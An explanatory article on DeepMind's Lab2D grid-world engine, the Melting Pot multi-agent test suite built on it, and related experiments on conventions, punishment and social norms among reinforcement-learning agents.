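# DeepMind Lab2D: the grid-world simulator behind Melting Pot

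## The 2020 release: why DeepMind built a two-dimensional simulator and how it works

DeepMind Lab2D is an open-source program for building small two-dimensional grid worlds in which several artificial agents act and learn at the same time. The worlds look something like a board game or an early video game. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, released the program in November 2020 with a short paper, *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020), by Beattie, Köppe and colleagues. The next year it became the engine of Melting Pot, a suite of more than 80 tests of how trained agents cope with situations they have not met before. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, presents the suite.

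### Agents, policies and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes a world, chooses actions and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses the next action based on what the agent has observed. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, often 1,000 steps long. Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world, and each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. This is harder than learning a single-player game because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

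The formal name for such a world is a partially observable Markov game. At every step the world is in some state s, which includes everything on the map. Agent i sees only a part of it, O(s, i), for example the squares around its position. All the agents act at once. Their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent gets its own reward. An agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

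Clean Up, a game that ships with Lab2D, shows what can go wrong when each agent pursues this goal alone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out its rules for five agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The map has an apple field and a river some distance away. Agents score only by eating apples, which earn 1 point each. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow back more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing at 40 percent. (The paper's appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125 times the waste level, which would make apples grow faster as waste increases, but the main text is clear that they grow more slowly.) Each episode begins with waste just above 40 percent, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans the river.

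Agents have to leave the orchard to clean up waste, which they remove with a beam. The apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the orchard. Each agent therefore does best by staying there while others clean, but if all five stay, they all get nothing. Agents can also fine each other with a second beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. For two players, it can be defined exactly with four payoffs. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have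 at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0, so both motives are present.

In a grid world such as Clean Up, though, an agent turns, walks and fires beams, and only its behavior over hundreds of steps amounts to cooperation or free-riding. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied these labels to whole policies. They trained policies of both kinds, matched them against one another and estimated the four payoffs from the results. Hughes and colleagues extended the method to larger groups by plotting what one more player would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. To produce reliable free-riders in Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean, and they gave the remaining agents a small reward for the group's success. The curves met the conditions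 for a social dilemma, and ordinary self-interested learners failed at the game, as expected. Hughes and colleagues got groups to succeed by adding a guilt-like penalty for earning more than others, and in those groups two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

### From three dimensions to two

DeepMind's earlier simulator, by contrast, was three-dimensional. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) built *DeepMind Lab* for training agents, using the engine of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game from 1999. They reasoned that an unknown but possibly large share of human and animal intelligence comes from the perceptual and physical richness of the environment, and would be unlikely to arise without it. They wanted agents to see in three dimensions from raw pixels and to move and aim precisely, and noted that the Atari games DeepMind had used extensively before were neither 3D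 nor first-person.

Leibo was also the first author of the 2017 work on social dilemmas, which used plain grids. In Gathering, one of its two games, two players collect apples, and a player hit twice by the other's beam is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples came back and how long a player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or absences were long, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful and absences were short.

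The other game, Wolfpack, rewards two hunters for being near the prey together when one of them catches it. When each game is reduced to four payoffs, both are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet Leibo and colleagues found a factor that encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, a difference they could not have seen from the payoffs alone. The finding is a good argument for experimenting on the environment itself, which requires being able to change it quickly and often.

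Lab2D came out of this style of work. VentureBeat's *DeepMind open-sources Lab2D, a grid-based environment for reinforcement learning research* (2020) quoted its developers, who described it as an extension of a popular internal system that suited research with "significant environment-side iteration". They did not name that system, and the 2017 paper mentions only "a 2D gridworld game engine", which may well have been the same system or a predecessor.

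The developers favored two-dimensional worlds partly because they need far less computing power than three-dimensional ones and usually run well without a graphics processor. They are also easier to understand, and the developers thought they lost little by leaving out the third dimension. Their example was Pong, which captures something basic about table tennis with three moving rectangles on a black background. Researchers had already used 2D worlds to study navigation, exploration, abstract reasoning, imperfect information and social complexity.

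A grid leaves out most of what the 2016 paper emphasized: depth, the need to look up and down, fine aiming, and objects that move continuously under something like real physics. Adding these would not change the incentives in Clean Up, which would be the same if the apples were round and cast shadows. But for a researcher studying whether a robot can find its way through a cluttered room, a grid removes much of the difficulty. The argument for 2D is therefore strong for the social questions that Lab2D's developers mostly cared about, but weaker as a general claim about intelligence.

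### How the engine works

A Lab2D world is a stack of grids called layers. Everything on the map is a piece, including walls, apples and the avatars that agents control. A position consists of two whole numbers, x and y, and the name of a layer, and it holds at most one piece. An avatar and an apple can therefore share a square if they are on different layers, but two avatars on the same layer cannot.

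Besides its position, a piece has an orientation (north, east, south or west) and a state. The designer of the world lists the possible states in advance, and each state is a small bundle of attributes:

- layer, the grid on which the piece sits
- sprite, the little picture that represents it on the screen
- groups, the sets to which it belongs, so that one rule can deal with, say, every bare apple tree at once
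- contact, a label that takes effect when another piece comes to share its square

Pieces change by switching from one state to another. An apple might have a ripe state, with a picture and a place on the apple layer, and an eaten state with neither.

The designer writes a game's rules as callbacks, short functions that the engine runs when a certain event happens to a piece in a certain state. Rules often depend on a piece's surroundings too, so the engine offers two kinds of search. A raycast follows a straight line from a square and returns the first piece in the way, as a beam that stops at walls requires. A query returns all the pieces within an area. A query would be useful in Harvest, the other game in the 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues, because an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 0.05 with three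 or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.

The core of the program, which keeps track of the pieces and draws the pictures, is written in C++, a language that runs fast but whose code is laborious to change. The rules of each game are written in Lua, a light scripting language common in video games, and the starting layout is a plain text file in which each character stands for a kind of piece. DeepMind Lab had already combined Lua rules with text maps in 2016. A researcher can widen a river by editing the text file, or make apples grow faster by changing the Lua rule, without changing the C++ code.

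The learning program usually runs outside the simulator and interacts with the simulated world through Python. Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab2D* project page also offers a C interface, which the older 3D simulator shares. It includes a sample agent that acts at random, which users can try in the game Clean Up.

One step of Clean Up shows how the parts work together. Suppose an avatar faces north with a ripe apple on the square in front of it.

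1. The agent's policy takes in the latest picture and chooses "forward". The Python program passes this action to the engine together with those of the other agents.
2. The Lua rule for avatars asks the engine to move the piece one square north. The engine checks that position on the avatar's own layer. A wall there would block the move, but the apple is on another layer, so the avatar goes through.
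3. Avatar and apple now share a square, which sets off a contact event. The apple's callback for contact with an avatar runs, adds 1 to that player's reward and switches the apple to its eaten state. The apple disappears from the map.
4. The engine draws the new scene for each player, and the Python program hands every agent its picture and its reward.
5. On later steps another rule goes through the group of eaten apples and turns some of them ripe again, with a probability that depends on the waste in the river.

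The agent starts without any of these rules. At each step it receives an image and a number, its reward, and over many thousands of steps it has to learn that apples bring reward. It is much harder to learn that cleaning the river leads to apples, because the reward comes later and may well go to another agent.

Each player can have its own view of the world, which may hide things that other players see. In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which ran Clean Up on Lab2D with four agents, every agent saw itself in blue and the others in red. Players can also be people. VentureBeat noted that the program can be used for behavioural experiments with humans, because an experimenter can watch the whole map while the participants see only their own parts of it.

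Lab2D provides information through three channels. Observations arrive at every step, and a researcher can add to the pictures anything else the world contains, such as the current amount of waste. Events arrive only when something specific happens, which could be one agent fining another. Properties are parameters that an outside program can read and set, so it can alter a world without rewriting the rules.

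### Running With Scissors

Beattie, Köppe and colleagues illustrated the system with Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors played by walking around. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues had introduced the game in *OPtions as REsponses* (2019), on a grid of 13 by 21 squares with 36 tiles holding rocks, papers or scissors. Half of the tiles have fixed items and the rest have random ones. Each of the two players starts with one item of each kind and picks up more by stepping on tiles. The episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if one player zaps the other at close range, and the score then depends on the players' inventories.

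To compute the score in the Lab2D version, turn each inventory into a vector of shares in the order rock, paper, scissors. Call the zapping player's vector v_row and the other player's v_col. The matrix A contains the familiar rules, with the zapping player's item at the left and the opponent's along the top:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
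| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The zapping player receives v_rowᵀ A v_col, and the other player receives the negative of that. Suppose the zapper has picked up three papers, so its inventory is one rock, four papers and one pair of scissors, and the opponent has picked up three rocks. Their vectors are then (1/6, 4/6, 1/6) and (4/6, 1/6, 1/6). Multiplying A by the opponent's vector gives (0, 1/2, −1/2), the payoffs that pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors would earn against this opponent. Weighting these payoffs by the zapper's own shares gives 4/6 × 1/2 − 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.25, so the zapper receives +0.25 and the opponent −0.25.

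The 2020 paper prints this formula without the subscripts that distinguish the two vectors. As printed, it would always give zero, because any mixture of items ties with itself. This is clearly a slip, since the original paper uses two separate vectors, and so does *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which describes the game again. The original also scales the scores differently, dividing each inventory by its length as a vector and multiplying the result by 100, but this doesn't change the winner.

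The score does not depend on which player zaps the other. If the rock collector had fired first, it would still have lost 0.25, because zapping only determines when the game ends. A player who has collected nothing beyond the starting items scores zero against any opponent. If the paper collector had carelessly stepped on a single pair of scissors, its win would have shrunk from 0.25 to about 0.14.

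Playing well means finding out what the opponent is collecting and then gathering whatever beats it. A player sees only a 4-by-4 window, so it can't simply watch the opponent, but it can walk to where the rocks should be and notice that they are gone. Vezhnevets and colleagues used the game to test whether agents could do this against 14 opponents they had not trained with. Twelve of these opponents had received extra reward during training for collecting one particular item, four for each of the three items. Standard learning methods did badly against them. A two-level agent that Vezhnevets and colleagues had built did better. Its upper level estimates what the opponent is doing and selects a response, and its lower level carries it out.

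### Speed and rivals

Beattie, Köppe and colleagues reported that a simple Lab2D world with two random agents, each receiving images of 80 by 80 pixels, ran at 250,000 frames per second on a single processor core. In 2016, Beattie and colleagues had measured the 3D simulator at about 200 to 290 frames per second without a graphics card, and about 870 to 1,000 with one, at nearly the same image size. Lab2D was therefore roughly a thousand times faster than the 3D simulator without a graphics card. The machines were different, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but no plausible difference in hardware would account for the whole gap.

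However, this figure is for a light load. Random agents don't run neural networks, so it measures only the simulator's speed, while in actual training the networks take time too. The simulator also slows down with more players and more complex rules.

Tim Rocktäschel, then a researcher at Facebook, and Julian Togelius, who directs the Game Lab at New York University, told VentureBeat that frameworks similar to Lab2D but with more capabilities had existed for years, and the article listed eight of them. They were partly right. *Griddly* (2020), which presented a rival system the same month Lab2D appeared, named Lab2D as its closest relative. It compared seven systems feature by feature and reported that Lab2D could not draw its pictures on a graphics processor. Lab2D also could not copy a game in progress and try out moves on the copy, which planning programs need.

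But the same comparison shows fewer options for research on groups. Only three of the seven systems supported ordinary multiplayer games: Griddly, Lab2D and GVGAI, an older framework for general video-game playing. The comparison also marks Lab2D as lacking adjustable partial views, which seems inconsistent with the separate view Lab2D gives each player. Grid worlds were not new in 2020. Lab2D's advantage was in the narrower area of games for several self-interested players, with rules that a researcher could rewrite in an afternoon. DeepMind could build on several years of its own experiments in that area.

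## Melting Pot, 2021 to 2023: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together adapt to one another's habits, so they may score well in training only because they know their partners. A group that always leaves the same two agents to clean the river in Clean Up can do well for millions of steps, then run out of apples in the first episode without them. Vezhnevets and colleagues had seen this problem on a small scale in Running With Scissors, where standard methods did badly against opponents they hadn't trained against. Melting Pot tests for it across many games.

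### A familiar world with new players

In most of machine learning, researchers test a system on examples it didn't see in training. For an agent that plays games, an unseen example is a new game, which takes a long time to build. Leibo and colleagues found a way to create tests with less work. When a game has several players, each agent is part of the others' environment, so replacing some of the players creates a new problem even if the map and rules stay the same. Researchers can train the new players with reinforcement learning.

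A Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world of a game: its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of pre-trained agents. A scenario puts some of these agents into the substrate with members of the focal population, the agents under test.

Researchers may train the focal population on the substrate by any method, including ones that let agents see one another's observations and rewards during training, but not against the background population. Learning stops before the test, so a policy can respond to the background agents only through its memory of what it has seen them do in that episode.

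In *Melting Pot*, DeepMind's announcement of the suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) used self-driving cars to explain the choice to test agents with unfamiliar partners. A car may meet weather or lighting that its makers did not train it for, or drivers who behave in unfamiliar ways. Melting Pot varies only the other agents. The agents being tested already know the map, so a good score is no evidence that they could cope with a different one.

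### Worlds and bots from reusable parts

A designer could write every substrate directly in Lab2D, but would soon be rewriting the same rules. Melting Pot therefore adds a layer of components that can be reused from one game to the next, as modern video-game engines do. A game object starts as an empty container, and the designer attaches components that give it abilities. Every object needs one component for its state and one for its position. Other components determine how it looks or make it an avatar that an agent can control. The designer then assigns a ready-made object to each character of the text map, and Melting Pot assembles the world.

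The background agents, which Leibo and colleagues call bots, take more work because each needs a particular character, such as a tireless cleaner or a free-rider. Designers can create these characters fairly easily by using the engine's events as rewards. For example, a bot that earns a point whenever it cleans some of the river will learn to clean, even though the real game gives rewards only for apples. The focal agents have a harder task because they must learn from images and the game's own rewards.

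Some bots behave in ways too complicated to train with a single reward. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning. To make such bots, Leibo and colleagues trained a neural network that receives a goal as an extra input. During training, they switched the goal at random intervals and rewarded the network for following the current one. During the test, a short hand-written program supplies the reciprocity by setting the goal to cleaning if enough other players are cleaning and to eating otherwise.

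In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two agents must guard the two entrances to a room of apples. Leibo and colleagues wanted bots that a partner could trust, but earlier work had shown that existing methods rarely produced such behavior. So they penalized bots during training for crossing a line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, where it guarded its entrance and harvested sustainably, so it looked trustworthy to a partner without having learned anything about trust.

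Before using a bot, the designers ran it with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected it if it did not behave as intended. They also trained many bots alongside a variety of others so that they would still work with the unfamiliar agents they would meet in the test.

### How a test becomes a score

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal agents in an episode. In a game with N players, m of them focal, it is

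R̄ = (1/m) × (c₁E[R₁] + c₂E[R₂] + … + c_N E[R_N])

Here E[Rᵢ] is the expected total reward of player i, and cᵢ is 1 if that player is focal and 0 if it is a bot. If three focal agents join four bots in Clean Up, the score is the average number of apples those three eat.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their conventions persist when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and usually do best by working out the conventions the other players follow. A maker of self-driving cars needs both tests, since it can't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. Some scenarios split the players evenly.

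The program fills each focal place with an independent random draw from the trained agents, so the same agent can fill several places. This penalizes a rigid division of labor. For example, if seven agents trained together in Clean Up and only two of them ever clean, the probability that none of four focal places gets a cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26 percent.

The 2021 version also had a universalization test, in which copies of a single agent fill every player slot. Leibo and colleagues summed it up as "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, for example, players earn food by keeping two chains of reactions going. Agents trained with OPRE, the two-level method from Running With Scissors, averaged 237.9 points in training and at least 138 in every scenario with bots. In the universalization test they averaged 1.5, because individual agents had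 specialized and relied on others to do the rest.

Raw returns vary enormously between games. An excellent agent might earn 0.1 in one scenario and 700 in another, so an average of raw returns would mean little. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescaled each result as

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

where the best and worst are those of all the agents compared on that scenario. They added two agents to mark the ends of the scale. One acts at random. The other, the "exploiter", trains directly on the test scenario, which the agents under test may not do. The exploiter should come out near 1 and the random agent near 0, though this often failed to happen.

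### Why the most cooperative agents could lose

The 2021 experiment covered 21 substrates, with two to sixteen players, and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues compared OPRE with A3C, a well-established general method, and V-MPO, a newer one that had done very well in single-player games. They also trained a prosocial variant of each, in which each agent learns from the group's average reward instead of its own. Every agent trained for a billion steps. Each method had only one training run per substrate, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

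V-MPO came first on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. The prosocial variants did worse overall than the selfish ones. This may be surprising, because the suite has so many social dilemmas.

Commons Harvest: Open shows how this can happen. Sixteen agents collect apples worth 1 point each in an open field. Apples grow back by the same rule as in the earlier game Harvest, but with lower probabilities: 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. With only one apple nearby, an apple takes an average of 1,000 steps to grow back, the length of an episode. The group does best if it never thins a patch that far, but an agent that spares the last apple may only be leaving it for another agent to take.

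In both scenarios, the bots harvest without restraint and readily use a beam that knocks other players out of the game. The table gives focal per-capita returns.

| | Training, 16 familiar agents | 14 focal agents, 2 bots | 10 focal agents, 6 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Prosocial A3C | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Selfish V-MPO | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
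| Exploiter | not tested | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Random | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The selfish agents get about 16 apples each regardless of whom they meet, because they strip the field early and a stranger can't do any further damage. Even the random agents do nearly twice as well in training, because they wander too slowly to exhaust the patches.

Prosocial A3C agents leave enough apples for the field to recover, which more than triples their return in training. Two greedy bots eliminate nearly all of that advantage by taking the apples the agents spare, and with six bots the prosocial agents get only a third of what selfish agents get. The designers intended agents to harvest with restraint and zap the bots whenever they came near a patch, but agents trained only with restrained partners have little reason to learn to guard the apples.

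Leibo and colleagues also attributed the poor results of prosocial agents in two other games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, to exploitation by defectors, because the agents had learned only to cooperate. But exploitation can't fully explain the poor results of prosocial agents. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 among themselves, but one that joined seven bots that always cooperate earned only 5.7, even though none of the bots was exploiting it. A rule of the game may explain this. When an encounter ends in a tie, the player that fired the beam stays and the other is out for 200 steps. An agent trained on the group's average reward gains little from being the one that stays, and among strangers that fire quickly, it may usually be the one that leaves.

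In Clean Up the result was the opposite. All three selfish methods scored 0.0 in training, because nobody cleaned and no apples grew. The prosocial variants scored 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO, and Leibo and colleagues judged that only these had learned policies significantly better than random. When three free-riding bots joined four focal agents, the selfish agents again scored nothing. Prosocial V-MPO agents lost most of their harvest because of the free-riders but still scored 28.4 each.

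Commons Harvest begins with apples on the trees, so a selfish group that grabs them at once is sure of about 16 each, whereas Clean Up has nothing to grab until somebody has done some work. A cooperative group that loses most of its harvest to strangers therefore does worse than a selfish group in Commons Harvest, but better in Clean Up. Leibo and colleagues concluded that doing well across the suite would require agents that can be selfish or prosocial, depending on the situation.

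A high score in Melting Pot doesn't necessarily mean that an agent treats others well. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single focal agent is placed among unconditional cooperators and scores well by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues suggested also measuring how much reward the bots earn and how evenly it is spread among them. The bots usually earned more with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly.

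### A larger suite and a different winner

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. It also added roles, which let players in one game differ in what they can see and do. Researchers know the possible roles in advance and train agents for each, but don't know which combination a test will use.

Daycare, a new two-player game, has one player act as a parent and the other as a child. The parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and is rewarded for eating any kind. The child can pick only from shrubs, can't tell them from trees, and can eat only one kind of fruit, which the parent cannot identify. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it throws a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward from eating. The child has to show what it wants, perhaps by standing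 at a tree and trying and failing to pick the fruit, and the parent has to notice.

Melting Pot no longer seems to include the universalization test. Google DeepMind's project page still lists two of the original aims, doing well across a range of social situations and doing well with strangers, but not this one. Leibo and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that because the test needs no bots, anyone could build it into training, and it would then no longer measure how agents cope with something new.

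The new benchmark used the same three methods and three training runs for each substrate. A3C was now called ACB, for "actor-critic baseline", because DeepMind's version had become very different from the original algorithm. ACB came first this time, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is PopArt, which rescales an agent's estimates of future reward. Without it, a game with rewards in the hundreds can cause far larger learning updates than one with rewards in the tenths, so a single set of training settings won't suit both. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but all three methods had it in 2022, when the simpler ACB overtook V-MPO.

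The 2021 scores fit this explanation. V-MPO had its clearest lead in competitive games such as King of the Hill, where a team can lose nearly 1,000 points in an episode. In one scenario A3C averaged −969.5 and OPRE −978.2, little better than the random agent's −990.4, while V-MPO averaged −3.2. But Agapiou and colleagues did not report results with and without PopArt, and they had also changed the computing setup, retuned the agents and added many scenarios. They suggested that OPRE might have suffered because they combined information about several opponents crudely, by averaging it. The 2021 ranking is probably weaker evidence about the three learning algorithms than it appeared to be.

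Prosocial agents again did worse overall but were again the only ones clearly better than random in Clean Up. But they now did best in Commons Harvest: Open, where they had previously done very badly with six unfamiliar partners. The game now had seven players instead of sixteen, with five focal agents and two bots in each scenario. In one scenario the bots were greedy but never used their beams. The agents had changed too, so it's impossible to tell from the two results which change made the difference. Even scenarios with the same name may differ between versions. In Clean Up, the bot that used to join in once one other player was cleaning now waits for two.

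### Where the scores mislead

Agents scored close to random in three groups of games: Collaborative Cooking, Running With Scissors and Capture the Flag. They failed at Collaborative Cooking, in which players must carry ingredients, fill a pot and deliver the soup, because they got no extra rewards for steps along the way. Earlier researchers had usually given such rewards, but Agapiou and colleagues left them out to treat all the games alike. Agents moving at random almost never complete a whole dish together, so they rarely discover that doing so earns a reward.

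The cooking scenarios also caused a problem for the scale, because the random agent did better than any trained one when the focal agent joined skilled bots. The random agent mostly stayed out of the way, while the trained agents interfered with competent cooks. There were already signs of this in the 2021 scores. In one version of the game, three bots did the cooking and a visiting agent shared the reward. A random visitor earned 198.6, and a selfish V-MPO agent earned 125.0.

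In Coins, a high score did not show that agents had learned to cooperate. Two players collect coins, half of them in each player's color. Any coin earns 1 point for the player who takes it, but taking one in the other player's color takes 2 points from that player. If both take every coin they can reach, each coin adds 1 point and, half the time, subtracts 2, so the expected total is zero. If they cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone, both get large positive returns. The random agent ended up far below zero. Suppose it got −100, an ordinary greedy agent 0 and the best agent tested 5. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the best agent 1, the greedy agent would score 100/105, or about 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

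The top of the scale was unreliable as well. In several scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, despite training on the test itself. Sometimes the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn from losing to them. In Clean Up with free-riders, the exploiter failed because it was selfish and the task required cleaning. When the exploiter fails, the best of the agents under test sets the top of the scale and scores 1, however badly it played.

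Commons Harvest: Open had the same fault in 2021. Alongside six greedy bots, selfish A3C agents got the highest return, 16.7, and therefore scored 1. In training, their return of 16.1 was the lowest and would have scored 0. They stripped the field both times. Judging whether agents cooperated requires looking at the raw returns and preferably watching some episodes.

Agapiou and colleagues asked readers not to judge particular algorithms by their results, because they had done only limited tuning and used small networks, with two image-processing layers and a memory of 128 units. The scores are baselines for off-the-shelf methods of 2021 and 2022, and they show which problems those methods did not solve.

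Later researchers have not always used the scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents agents that communicate while learning to predict their world, reports results on Daycare, a mining game and two cooking games only with the original training partners. It also replaces individual rewards with a single shared total. These choices are reasonable for a study of teamwork, but they leave out unfamiliar partners and conflicts of interest. The 2023 public contest included both, according to Foerster, Conitzer and colleagues.

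## Experiments on norms, punishment and reputation in these worlds

In Clean Up, groups succeeded only when researchers changed the agents' rewards to make them care about one another. Real communities that share a river or a fishery can't change their members this way, and rely instead on norms about who should do what, on punishment and on reputation. Researchers at DeepMind have studied all three in grid worlds by changing one feature of a world or an agent and comparing the results.

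### A harvest that rewards agreement

In Allelopathic Harvest, all agents gain if the group grows berries of one color, but they prefer different colors. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game a month before Lab2D's release and does not name the engine. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) later used a smaller version in Melting Pot, which runs on Lab2D.

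The smaller version has 16 agents and 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. Agents can replant a site in another color. At each step, the probability that a berry appears on an empty site is

p = 0.0000025 × (number of sites of the same color)

If the colors are evenly split, each has 128 sites and p is 0.00032. If all 384 sites have one color, p is 0.00096, three times as high. Over 1,000 steps, the whole map then produces at most about 369 berries, compared with 123 under an even split.

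Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The following figures assume that each agent eats an equal share of everything that grows. With an even mix of colors, each agent earns about 10 points in 1,000 steps. On an all-red map, the agents that prefer red earn 46 and the others 23. On an all-blue map, where nobody gets their preferred color, everyone earns 23. Every agent therefore earns more with any single color than with the mix.

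Getting there is hard because when one agent plants a color, others may replant the same sites in a different color. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent does best by leaving the work to others.

The original game had 24 agents, 685 plants and five colors. Köster, McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether conventions could form by habit, through trial and error, without reasoning about what others expect. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 were split among three colors. Red gradually spread, and two of the smaller groups learned to plant it even though they preferred other colors. But the agents never made the whole map one color. Even when all 24 preferred the same color, an individual agent no longer benefited from planting more of it once it covered about 58 percent of the map. Agents that started on a map of one color left it unchanged, so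 they could maintain a complete convention even though they could not create one.

Two other results complicate the comparison with human conventions. When four groups were the same size, the color the researchers made brightest won. Köster, McKee and colleagues compared this to the way people settle on an option that stands out, but the result also depends on how the agents' networks add up pixel values. Conventions also formed more fully when the researchers disabled the beam that temporarily removes other players. Giving agents a way to punish each other does not by itself create a norm, since they can also use it to drive rivals away from food.

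### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether punishment would help if agents tended to punish the same behavior as everyone else. They gave each agent a classifier, a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. In Allelopathic Harvest it works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is in range to hit another with its beam, all agents receive a record of what it saw and whether it fired.
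2. Each agent's classifier learns from these records to tell punished behavior from tolerated behavior.
3. An agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty of 0.4 for firing when it does not.
4. After 100 million steps the classifier stops learning, while the agent's policy continues to learn.

The classifier can work from a single picture because an agent's color shows its recent behavior. An agent takes the color of the berry it last planted and may turn gray when it eats, so a gray agent is probably a free-rider. An agent that is hit freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

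The comparison group used the same learning algorithm without the classifier or the bonus. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier got one color onto more than half of the sites on average. They also earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted this gain but did not state its size. The results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue.

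The classifier also helped in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, agents changed how they used the beam. The gain did not come from less punishment, since the number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the Clean Up version.

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time in the Clean Up version, with ten runs for each change. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than those with public records, but better than the comparison group. Making the bonus and the penalty equal reduced the return slightly. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that once a behavior disappears, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops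 classifying it as something the group punishes.

### What the designers built in

These norms may reflect the experiment's design. Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents a beam that harms whoever it hits, made its use public, colored agents by their recent work and rewarded them for punishing what others punish. Given these choices, it is not very surprising that groups converged on some norm.

The designers also changed the rules after agents learned to keep recoloring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders. Under the new rule, the more one color dominates, the less likely an agent is to turn gray after eating. If the leading color covers 90 percent of the sites, an agent that eats turns gray only one time in ten.

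They answer the broader objection by saying that no behavior in the game is wrong in itself, because the classifier learns only from what the group has punished before. The blue outcomes support this, since a designer who had picked the norm would be unlikely to have picked that one. They accept that the method could also produce harmful or unfair norms, and consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, which have many such norms.

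The experiment explains well which norm emerges, but not why there is a norm at all. It shows that if individuals tend to punish what others punish, chance patterns in early behavior can grow into a shared rule. Vinitsky and colleagues took this tendency from earlier research on humans, and their experiment offers no new evidence that people have it.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2020) predates Lab2D's release. It tested whether a pointless rule could help a group learn to enforce a useful one. Agents collected 24 kinds of berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. This delay made it hard for agents to learn which kind was poisonous.

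The researchers compared three conditions: no rules, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the same taboo plus one on a harmless berry. When an agent broke a taboo, the other agents saw it change color. An agent that then hit the offender with a beam gained a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20. With the extra, pointless taboo, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning.

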